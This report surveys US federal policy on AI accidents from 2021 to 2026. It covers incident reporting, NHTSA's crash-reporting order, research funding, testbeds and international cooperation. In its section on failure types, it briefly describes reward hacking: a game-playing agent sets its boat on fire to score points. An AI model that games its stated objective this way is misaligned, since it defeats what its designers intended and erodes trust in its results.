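# Federal policy on AI accidents in the United States: the main actions, 2021 to 2026

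## What an AI accident is and which federal powers apply

An AI accident is unintended harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes by failing or behaving unexpectedly. Familiar examples include wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match and crashes of partly automated cars. Since 2021 the United States government has tried to make such accidents rarer by collecting reports of them, funding research, writing standards, testing models and working with other governments. Much of this work depends on cooperation. The Congressional Research Service, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that Congress had enacted no law giving the government broad authority over how companies develop or use AI. A House member was still rewriting one proposal for such a law, the FRONTIER Act, at the end of November 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November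 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Accidents, near misses and misuse

A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. In misuse, by contrast, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, against the intentions of the company that built it. Arnold and Toner (2021) separated accidents from misuse in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Much of the worry at the time was about drone swarms and authoritarian surveillance, but they argued that accidents were urgent too and proposed four federal actions to address them.

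Hoffmann (2025) tested such distinctions on real cases in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. She drew on more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of over 1,200 harms and near misses, and found six routes to harm. The intentional routes are systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional routes are failures of the AI itself, failures of the people overseeing it, and what she calls integration harm, where a working system does damage because of the setting it is used in.

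Integration harm is hard to classify as an accident because it can occur when nothing has malfunctioned. Hoffmann's example is Amazon's search engine, which ranked products that spread vaccine misinformation above accurate ones while working normally. Arnold and Toner discuss a similar case, in which social media algorithms promote conspiracy theories because users find them engaging. They treat it as a failure in how the designers specified the goal. The classification matters because a duty to report "malfunctions" would not cover either case if the company insisted that its software had worked as designed.

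Intent is also hard to establish. Many cases of negligence, and some in which a company disregarded an obvious danger, fall between deliberate harm and harm that nobody could have foreseen. Outsiders rarely see how the company made its decision, so Hoffmann treats cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. Any count of "accidents" based on press reports will therefore include some cases of recklessness.

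An incident can be both an accident and misuse when an attacker exploits a fragile system. Researchers have made advanced computer vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on them. Someone who did this on a public road would be an attacker, but the crash would also stem from a weakness in the car's software. Arnold and Toner imagine a more serious case in which insurgents steal the code of an Air Force targeting aid, work out which painted patterns it will mistake for enemy vehicles, and paint those patterns on school buses. The police or the military can pursue the attacker, but somebody still has to repair the software, so work on preventing accidents also helps protect against some attacks.

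### Three kinds of failure

Arnold and Toner sort failures with a scheme that Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at the AI company DeepMind developed.

A *robustness* failure occurs when abnormal or unexpected input makes a system malfunction. In one of the brief's invented scenarios, a windstorm disrupts the sensors at a chemical plant, but the control software keeps showing "safe". Operators therefore leave the exhaust vents open while a production run fills the plant with chlorine gas. If someone had shut the vents in time, this would have been a near miss. AI systems are especially prone to such failures when conditions differ from those in their training data, a change that engineers call distributional shift.

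In a *specification* failure, the system pursues the goal its designers wrote down, but that goal leaves out something they cared about. A navigation app would fail this way if it sent drivers through an evacuated neighbourhood during a wildfire because the roads there were empty. Researchers have seen a purer form in the laboratory, known as reward hacking, where a system meets its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose. In one video game, a boat learned to set itself on fire to earn points.

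*Assurance* failures occur when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. In a real case Hoffmann describes, the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition software to catch people sitting an English test in place of applicants for British visas. Over three years the software flagged an implausible 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet the reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

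Better testing can provide only limited assurance about modern AI systems. Engineers could test many older automated systems exhaustively, or prove mathematically that they would stay within bounds. A modern AI system performs millions or billions of calculations behind each action, which leaves far too many possibilities to check. Developers can examine a sample of its decisions, which may show that it behaves acceptably on average but gives little confidence about extreme cases. Government laboratories face the same limit as companies.

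An accident does not require an advanced model, either. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allotted hours of home care to disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and produced wrong results for more than 19% of the programme's beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. Hoffmann concludes from cases like this that harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and she criticises rules that use computing power as a stand-in for danger. Her evidence covers harms only up to October 2025 and comes from a database that relies on journalists, and past incidents cannot show how bad a rare failure of a far more capable model would be. Still, a law that covers only the largest models would not have helped the patients in Arkansas.

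### Five conditions that make accidents likelier

Arnold and Toner derived five risk factors from early AI accidents and the history of other technologies. The list is informed judgement, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

Competitive pressure raises the risk of accidents because companies and militaries that fear falling behind are more likely to release faulty systems and to cut corners on testing and training. The brief's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which involves no machine learning. Boeing developed the aircraft in haste to match an Airbus model, and two crashes killed hundreds of people. System complexity also raises the risk. When many components depend on each other in opaque ways, one error can spread through the whole system, and engineers struggle to detect it or trace its cause.

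Speed is a risk because an AI system can act before a human operator realises that anything is wrong. Untrained or distracted users are another risk, since a simple interface hides how error-prone a tool is, and even trained people lose concentration after hours of watching a machine that usually works. On the road, these two risks reinforce each other. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, uses the term "automation complacency" for drivers trusting an assistance system too much and no longer monitoring it. Its investigators found many crashes in which the system had handed control back less than one second before impact. Hoffmann reports that the agency partly blamed the manufacturers' design choices, which is reasonable because training cannot enable a driver to respond in so little time.

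The fifth condition is the number of copies in use. If every car in a fleet runs the same image recognition software, a single flaw can make any of them crash. General-purpose models increase this risk because many products may run on one model.

### The federal instruments and how long they last

Federal officials can respond to these risks with laws, orders, money or persuasion. The choice determines who has to comply and whether the measure lasts after a change of president.

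**Statutes** passed by Congress can bind companies, individuals and agencies, within the limits of the Constitution. A court can strike down a statute, but a president cannot repeal or amend one alone, according to congressional researchers cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*. Statutes are hard to pass. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them as provisions in spending or defence legislation. The Congressional Research Service considers the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 arguably the most expansive. The Act deals largely with research and coordination, but it also supplies the legal definition of AI, found in the U.S. Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. In short, the definition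 covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set.

An **executive order** is a written directive from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if the president draws on Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. Most orders address government officials, and a president usually needs authority from a statute to impose duties on a private company. Presidents can issue orders quickly, but any later president can revoke them just as quickly, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's main AI order on returning to office in January 2025. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on delegated power, and courts can stop agencies from carrying out an unlawful one.

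An executive order can do little by itself, as a recent order on vocabulary shows. Trump called for a new name for AI at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, and Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported that it would apply to official documents. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which tells executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers normally use the term for a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every domain, as Business Today explains in *'AI is like fake news'*, so the official usage could cause confusion. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advises clients that the order changes no statute,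 requires nothing of private parties and carries no penalty. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Only Congress can adopt one, and doing so could change the reach of every law that relies on the present definition. Statutes still use "artificial intelligence" for now, and this report uses "AI".

**Agency rule.** An agency can issue rules that bind private companies, but only in the field Congress has assigned to it. Before issuing a rule, it must normally publish a proposal and consider public comments, and a court can set aside a rule that goes beyond the statute. The agency generally has to repeat this process to withdraw a rule, which makes rules harder to undo than executive orders. New leadership can usually drop guidance and policy statements at once.

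**Conditions on government purchasing and use.** The government can decide what AI its agencies may use and on what terms they buy it. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directed agencies to adopt risk management practices and to give priority to AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". Such a memorandum binds agencies but affects vendors only through contracts, so a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore it. A new president can also reverse conditions of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes an example unrelated to AI. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed this in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in 2009.

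Existing law already lets regulators investigate a defective car or sue a company that deceives its customers, whether or not AI is involved. Opponents of new regulation rely heavily on this fact to argue that current powers are enough. Supporters reply that AI can behave dangerously in unpredictable ways, and that it is unclear who would be liable for its errors. Enforcement often begins after people have been hurt, which limits its value as prevention. It applies to anyone the underlying statute covers. A new agency head can make enforcement a lower priority without any change in the law, but judgments and settlements already in force remain.

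**Research money.** A grant binds only the recipient, and only to the terms of the grant. Congress can also endorse research without providing much money for it. The defence authorisation act for 2021 called on the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to invest in "trustworthy AI", but Arnold and Toner wrote some months later that it was not yet clear how much they would invest. Congress approves most such funding one year at a time, so a programme can lose its funding without being repealed.

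**Voluntary agreement.** A pledge binds nobody directly, and a company can abandon it at will. The accord on AI safety controls that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes several ways such a pledge might acquire legal force. Regulators could treat a broken commitment as a deceptive practice, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company's departure from its public commitment amounted to a material misrepresentation. Customers could write the same terms into their contracts, which would extend them to firms that never signed. Over time, the commitments might also shape what counts as reasonable care. These are the firm's forecasts, and it cites no court decision applying the accord.

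### The institutions that recur

Responsibility for AI accidents is spread across agencies with very different powers, and several of the most prominent cannot compel a private company to do anything.

| Institution | What it may do |
|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Write voluntary standards and test models by agreement with developers; neither is a regulator |
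| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Set terms for agencies' own use and purchase of AI; review draft executive orders |
| Department of Homeland Security and its cyber agency, CISA | Help protect critical infrastructure, mainly through advice and information sharing; direct civilian agencies to fix security flaws |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Designate models with advanced cyber capability under an executive order of June 2026 |
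| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigate and sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Require crash reports, investigate vehicle defects and order recalls |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Review many medical devices, including those that use AI, before sale; order recalls of dangerous ones |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Fund research and attach conditions to its grants |
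| Congress | Pass statutes, provide money, hold hearings and issue subpoenas |

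## The four actions proposed in 2021

In July 2021 Arnold and Toner ended their brief on AI accidents with four actions they considered central to any federal agenda on the problem. They recommended that the government collect reports of accidents and near misses, fund safety research, build standards and testing capacity, and work with other countries. The recommendations came from a university research centre and had no legal force. Arnold and Toner wrote that technical progress and consumer pressure might make AI safer without new policy, but probably not by enough.

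### The groundwork in law

The four proposed actions could build on a law Congress had enacted six months earlier, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021. The $740 billion defence measure became law on 1 January 2021, when the Senate voted to override President Trump's veto, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021).

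One part of it, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, organised the government's own work on AI and placed no requirements on companies. It required the White House science office to set up a coordinating office, which opened on 12 January 2021 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development*, 2021). A committee of agencies had two years to write a strategic plan that included support for research on safety and security. The Commerce Department also had to appoint outside advisers, whose advice is not binding. Under the U.S. Code, their duties include advising the president on whether federal work deals adequately with safety, and on who is responsible when an AI system breaks an existing law.

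NIST received most of the practical work. Congress gave it two years to work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with common definitions of terms such as safety and robustness. The U.S. Code also authorises money for NIST's AI work, starting at $64 million in fiscal 2021 and rising to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025. An authorisation only permits later spending bills to provide the money. For fiscal 2025, NIST asked for $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Recommendations*. That is about half the authorised amount.

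The law ordered the National Science Foundation to fund research on trustworthy AI and let it create research institutes with renewable five-year funding. The Department of Energy's programme focused instead on large simulations and scientific data, including control systems for energy, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*, which Arnold and Toner cite. The Pentagon had 180 days to assess whether it had the money and expertise to ensure that the AI it bought was "ethically and responsibly developed".

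Stanford HAI reviewed every AI provision in the law and listed none on accident reporting. The closest provision required NIST to write guidance on voluntary data sharing between companies, research centres and agencies in order to advance AI research. An accident repository would therefore have been new, while the proposals on research and standards extended programmes that Congress had already approved.

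The wider debate that year was about spending and international rivalry. Four months before the brief, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, published its final report. NSCAI (2021) recommended a large, sustained increase in federal money for AI research and a new National Technology Foundation. According to GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report*, the commission also warned that the United States risked falling behind because of advances in China and Russia. Arnold and Toner do not cite the commission, but their audience was already considering billions in new AI spending, and they wanted some of it to go to safety.

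### What Arnold and Toner proposed

**An accident repository.** The government would consider creating a shared collection of reports on how AI systems fail, including near misses. Arnold and Toner point to two precedents, the National Transportation Safety Board's database of aviation incidents and the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies and officials exchange intelligence about cyber threats.

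Companies have reasons to keep their failures private, since rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers could use the information against them. Arnold and Toner therefore suggest that the government could protect sensitive commercial information in the reports, develop common reporting standards, or require companies to disclose certain kinds of incident. They do not choose between these options, although they note that Congress was then considering mandatory reporting of cyber incidents. The choice matters because mandatory disclosure is the only part of the four actions that would require private companies to do anything.

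Protecting trade secrets would not remove the fear of being sued. In December 2023, NAIAC, the group of advisers appointed under the 2020 Act, came closer to addressing that fear. Its *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) suggested a "safe harbor", or a test bed, for sharing information, including about adverse events.

**Money for safety research.** Government and industry were investing billions of dollars a year in AI research and development, and Arnold and Toner, citing a 2019 article, wrote that almost none of it went to safety. They proposed federal funding for research on the failures of robustness, specification and assurance described in the previous section, and on making AI engineering more rigorous. They did not propose an amount. As precedents, they cited federal research that contributed to secure communication protocols and to the sensors used in modern airbags.

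**A National AI Testbed.** In 2021 there was no accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a working system for accident risk. Arnold and Toner wanted Congress to fund, and NIST to build, a digital platform with standard datasets, code and testing environments, where engineers could stress-test public and private systems. They thought specialised regulators, such as the FDA and the Federal Communications Commission, could also help develop tests. They did not propose requiring systems to pass these tests before sale.

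Congress adopted part of the idea in August 2022. An amendment now in the U.S. Code allows, but does not require, NIST to establish testbeds, including ones that examine what makes AI systems fail, malfunction or succumb to attack. NIST has since started a programme to evaluate models on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In 2026 a bill in Congress, the Future of AI Innovation Act, again proposed voluntary standards, testbeds and international cooperation.

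**Working across borders.** Arnold and Toner argued that American safety efforts would achieve more if they drew on the research capacity and market power of allies. They suggested working through joint research programmes, the International Organization for Standardization, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies.

They also raised the possibility of working with China, which faces the same accident risks. This went further than the 2020 Act, in which Congress supported cooperation with "strategic allies". One of the brief's scenarios shows why a rival might have an interest in the safety of American AI. An American missile defence system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a missile launch and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory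 strike.

### How the four fit together

Arnold and Toner list the actions separately, but each supplies something that another needs. Reports show researchers how systems fail in use. Research explains those failures and finds remedies, which standards bodies and testers can turn into checks for other companies to run. Foreign partners can adopt those checks and send back their own reports. If one action is missing, the others lose much of their value. Testers can look only for failures they have already imagined if they have no reports, and a repository would collect reports of problems that nobody knows how to fix if there were no research.

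The brief's invented power company is a good case for testing Arnold and Toner's proposals, although they do not do so themselves. Enercorp, a large utility, uses software called OptiVolt to start power plants and shut them down. OptiVolt acts on minute-by-minute predictions of prices and profits from a model trained on years of energy market data. One day, during routine debugging, an engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated figures showing a massive surplus of electricity into a public data feed. The mistake lasts a few seconds, but by then OptiVolt has shut down several major plants and the whole region has lost power.

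Everybody would know about the blackout, so a report would be useful mainly for explaining the cause. That would take evidence from both the grid operator, which knows about the false figures, and Enercorp, which knows how its software reacted to them. Each could blame the other, and under a voluntary scheme either could stay silent. If both reported, other utilities would learn that a few seconds of bad data can shut down a power station, and some might find near misses in their own records.

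Researchers could then study how to make a model recognise implausible data and fall back on a safe setting. NIST could add a simulated grid to the testbed and feed false data showing a power surplus to any dispatch software a company brought in. A standards body might recommend that such software check a second source of data before it shuts down several plants at once. A utility in another country could run the same test before buying the software.

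The scenario continues with a second accident, which shows that fixing one flaw does not prevent failures from others. A year later, Enercorp is using a new version of the software that detects and discards obviously wrong data. An unprecedented heat wave sends electricity prices soaring, and the software makes huge profits by moving production rapidly between plants, but its algorithm does not account for wear on the equipment. In the fifth week, dozens of turbines fail and the blackouts return.

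The filter for bad data does not prevent the turbine breakdown, because the breakdown is a specification failure and the original blackout was a robustness failure. A test based only on the original report would also miss the breakdown. Testers could catch it by simulating a long heat wave with turbines that wear out, but somebody would have to think of that combination.

The better chance of preventing the second round of blackouts comes during the heat wave, when staff at the plants might notice that the turbines were running beyond their limits and file a near-miss report. This would work only if the scheme covered near misses and Enercorp let its staff report on software that was earning it a great deal of money. Even then, none of the four actions would give an official the power to make Enercorp switch the software off.

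### The case for a voluntary start

Apart from a possible duty to disclose certain incidents, the plan depends on voluntary cooperation. It gives no office the power to stop a system, audit a developer or compensate victims. People who lost money or were hurt in Enercorp's blackouts could bring only the claims that existing law allowed. Relying on cooperation fits badly with Arnold and Toner's own warning about competitive pressure. Companies that cut corners to keep up with rivals are the least likely to volunteer for a testbed, so NIST would probably see the more careful developers first.

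Beginning this way nevertheless made sense in 2021. An official who orders a company to stop using an unsafe system needs a definition of "unsafe", and an auditor needs a standard to audit against, but neither existed. Six months after the brief, *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) found that the country still had no uniform method or infrastructure for ensuring that AI systems were secure and robust. Huang proposed something narrower than a national testbed, covering only AI that the government buys to provide services to the public. She thought a standard test for every type of model and every use would be extremely difficult to create.

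Agencies were not ready to regulate AI either. A 2020 executive order had required them to make plans for AI and identify their regulatory powers over it, but only 12% complied, according to the Mercatus Center. New enforcement powers would have gone mostly to agencies that had not identified the powers they already had.

Modest steps also made political sense. Congress had just approved voluntary standards and research programmes, though as a small part of a defence bill that many members supported for other reasons. Arnold and Toner were largely asking Congress to fund and extend work that agencies had already been told to do. A new regulator would have needed a separate law, which would have been much harder to argue for.

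These reasons are stronger for audits and stop orders than for the other missing powers. Officials can require companies to report a crash or a blackout before anyone has agreed on what safe AI is, and the federal road-safety regulator imposed this requirement for automated cars in 2021. Congress could also decide who pays for an accident without first settling how to test AI systems for accident risk, though Arnold and Toner do not discuss liability.

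Waiting also has drawbacks, and the brief contains evidence of them. Arnold and Toner warn that companies could still be using the models of 2020 decades later, just as airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960. A voluntary test may keep a faulty new product off the market if the developer cares about the result, but it does little about an old system whose owner does not want to replace it. The government needs legal power to deal with such systems. Arnold and Toner called their measures "initial" but set no date or condition for moving to compulsory ones.

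A strategy of building capacity first also depends on Congress maintaining it. Under the U.S. Code, the National AI Initiative ends on 1 January 2031. National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Written Submission for the Record* (2026), a letter for a House subcommittee hearing in January 2026, presents renewal of the National AI Initiative Act as a way to give federal AI evaluations a lasting legal basis. Five years after Congress passed the Act, those evaluations still relied heavily on coordination by the executive branch.

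## Incident reporting, from the 2021 crash-reporting order

In June 2021, the road-safety regulator NHTSA began to require crash reports for cars with automated driving features, a month before Arnold and Toner raised the idea of compulsory disclosure. Its Standing General Order is binding and has remained in force through a change of president. In a letter to the agency, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety called it the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles (IIHS 2026). No comparable federal requirement covers general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and coding agents.

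### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) rests on an existing law, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which lets the agency order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The agency served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Only the companies named in the order have to report, so car owners and independent dealers have no duties under it. As of May 2026, the order named 106 companies.

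The order covers two kinds of technology. A Level 2 driver assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay attentive. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5), such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. Before 2021, NHTSA had little timely information about either. Carmakers sent it quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries, but only when someone outside the company had alleged a defect. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that those reports did not identify vehicles with automation.

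Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a serious crash within five calendar days of learning about it. A crash is serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". A crash involving an automated driving system is also serious if a vehicle needs a tow. Companies must report less serious crashes of these systems by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car hit another vehicle. They do not have to file monthly reports for Level 2 systems. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

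A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, or if the driver had tried to switch it on. Without that window, companies could leave out the many crashes in which the software returns control to the driver less than a second before impact.

The first version set tighter deadlines, giving companies one day to report the most serious crashes and requiring an update on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). An amendment in August 2021 made no substantive changes. A second amendment, in force from 15 May 2023, added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of an "engaged" system, according to Walters and Watkins' *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023).

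The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and abolished the one-day deadline. It also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash and the monthly forms from companies with nothing to report. NHTSA argued that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about the most noteworthy crashes. The longer deadline therefore probably makes little difference in ordinary cases, but NHTSA now depends on companies contacting it voluntarily for the fastest warning of the most serious crashes.

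In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting scheme for three more years. Most of the 14 public comments supported an extension and proposed changes. The agency kept the order as it was, and declined to require reports of near misses because doing so would add to companies' work (NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026)). The current order runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation, which would be more durable.

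### What the crash reports can and cannot show

NHTSA says it has reviewed "thousands" of reports since 2021 but gives no exact number. It expects to receive 9,574 reports per year in the future, including updates. About 3,700 of these would be first reports on Level 2 systems, and about 5,400 would be first reports on automated driving systems. There are fewer crashes than reports because several companies may report the same crash. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an agency analysis, covered 1,493 unique crashes with an automated driving system engaged.

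These totals cannot be used to rank manufacturers by safety. NHTSA writes in its *Summary Report* that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric". Some crashes are reported more than once, but the bigger problem is that companies do not have to report their mileage or the size of their fleets, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the order's data alone. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 100 crashes in a year after driving 50 million miles, and another reports 20 after driving 2 million. The first company reported five times as many crashes, but it had 2 per million miles while the second had 10. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* gives a real count, which could be a good record or a poor one depending on how far the cars had driven.

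Even adjusted for mileage, companies' crash counts would not be directly comparable, because motorway miles differ from miles in a crowded city. Some companies also learn about far more of their crashes than others. A car that automatically transmits crash data alerts its maker almost at once, whereas the maker of a less connected car may hear nothing unless the owner complains. NHTSA notes in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the first company may report more crashes because it has better data. Ranking manufacturers by raw counts would therefore penalise the one that monitors its cars most closely.

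The order can miss even fatal crashes, as two involving Ford's BlueCruise system show. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of the other, in Philadelphia, after a month, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contacted it. Ford was collecting data from its vehicles to evaluate the system, but had not designed the programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports (2026) therefore argues that any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles should have a duty to find and report crashes. NHTSA replied that a company's duty already begins when it receives information from any source, but a company that does not look for crashes can still truthfully say it knew nothing.

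The agency also refused to add mileage to the reports. It describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it can request mileage when it investigates. The choice is defensible for detecting defects, since several similar crashes deserve attention whatever the distance driven. But without mileage, the public and Congress cannot tell from the data whether the cars are becoming safer. Robotaxi companies run their own fleets and could probably report monthly mileage easily. Makers of Level 2 cars would find it harder because most of those cars belong to private owners.

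Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the name of the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be secret. The issue came up again in November 2026 in Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026). They described three more filings involving deaths and questioned what the public could learn from redacted federal records.

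NHTSA can act on the reports by investigating vehicles with automated features and having them recalled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The agency says that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. In September 2026 it opened an investigation into comma.ai and its openpilot driver assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026). In 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because their software made them hit chains, gates and other barriers. NHTSA also draws on complaints, police reports and the press, so outsiders can seldom tell how much the order contributed to a particular case.

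### Medical devices and the AI Incident Database

Manufacturers of medical devices, including those that use AI, have a similar duty to report malfunctions to the FDA. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the agency's central database, because the law requires them to. The estimate covers devices in general, and it suggests that the FDA would know little about device failures if reporting were voluntary.

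A reporting duty based on malfunctions is harder to apply to AI. A car crash is obvious, but when software overlooks a tumour, the mistake may not show for months, and the doctor may never connect the late diagnosis with the software. The manufacturer could also argue that the software worked as designed. Even a complete set of reports would not give an error rate without the number of scans the software had read, just as crash reports do not give a crash rate without the number of miles driven.

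The AI Incident Database covers every industry and has no legal powers. It opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit media reports of harm, which editors review and group by incident. In September 2023 it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents (Dixon and Frase, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, 2024). By the time of Hoffmann's 2025 study, it had more than 1,200 entries. The increase partly reflects the spread of AI, but press interest in AI failures has also grown, and the data cannot show how much each contributed.

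Because the database relies on the press, it is more likely to include failures that make good stories, such as a chatbot giving harmful advice to people with eating disorders. A faulty forecast inside a factory may never reach a reporter, and a near miss is even less likely to. Entries also differ greatly in scale. A simple count would give equal weight to two incidents that volunteers submitted in mid-2023, one about a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon and the other about more than 736 crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot.

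A second public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023, but it classifies harms differently, so the two are hard to combine. Wei and Heim add that independent databases often lack the technical detail needed to prevent similar incidents. Journalists can establish that a system failed, but the developer usually holds the records that would explain why.

### Lessons from nine industries

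Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They found that the first decision is whether a system should help people learn from failures or hold somebody responsible for them. Few systems do both well, because learning requires candid reports and the threat of a fine discourages them. Several other choices follow from this decision.

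Governments usually make reporting compulsory for serious harm. Such requirements can change behaviour as well as produce information. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Exemptions can weaken these laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

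A regulator is the natural recipient of compulsory reports because it can act on what it learns. But people reporting their own mistakes are more likely to trust an agency that cannot punish them. NIST is such an agency for AI, but it could not compel a developer to answer a follow-up question.

Near misses are the most plentiful source of lessons. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A reporting system limited to injuries and deaths would miss most of these incidents.

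Individuals often don't report incidents because they fear reprisals. Full anonymity protects them but can make a report impossible to check. A confidential system is a compromise in which the agency knows who sent the report but doesn't disclose the name. Companies that are legally required to report can seldom do so anonymously.

Incident reports prevent accidents only if someone investigates the cause and changes the system. The NTSB, which investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, exposed the gap in Ford's crash reporting. Dixon and Frase want a similar independent board to investigate significant AI incidents.

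Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and other aviation workers can also report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1975. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. The system had received more than two million reports by 2023.

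Aviation's two reporting channels suit different kinds of event. A duty to report, backed by penalties, works for crashes because an airline can hardly hide one and officials need the facts quickly. But a pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and corrects the mistake in time may be the only person who knows about it. Officials would struggle to enforce a duty to report this, and the prospect of punishment would give the pilot a reason to say nothing. Protection from punishment gives the FAA information it would otherwise not get. The Standing General Order makes reporting compulsory but has no equivalent protected channel.

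Copying the structure does not guarantee success. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers might be equally reluctant to join one, since they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details of their models. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

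Dixon and Frase's hybrid proposal would extend the aviation model to AI in every sector. Companies would have to report specified incidents, while professionals and organisations outside the mandate could report voluntarily. The public, including journalists, could report through a third channel. The federal government would set minimum requirements for the information collected, and each agency could adapt them to its own field. NHTSA and the FDA could then keep their own systems and still produce comparable data.

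The public channel would need help from companies. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and 10% told a government agency. Dixon and Frase left the hardest questions to later work, including which incidents companies would have to report. Their plan would also have to keep the channels legally separate, or fear of enforcement in the first channel would discourage people from using the second.

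### The gap for general-purpose AI

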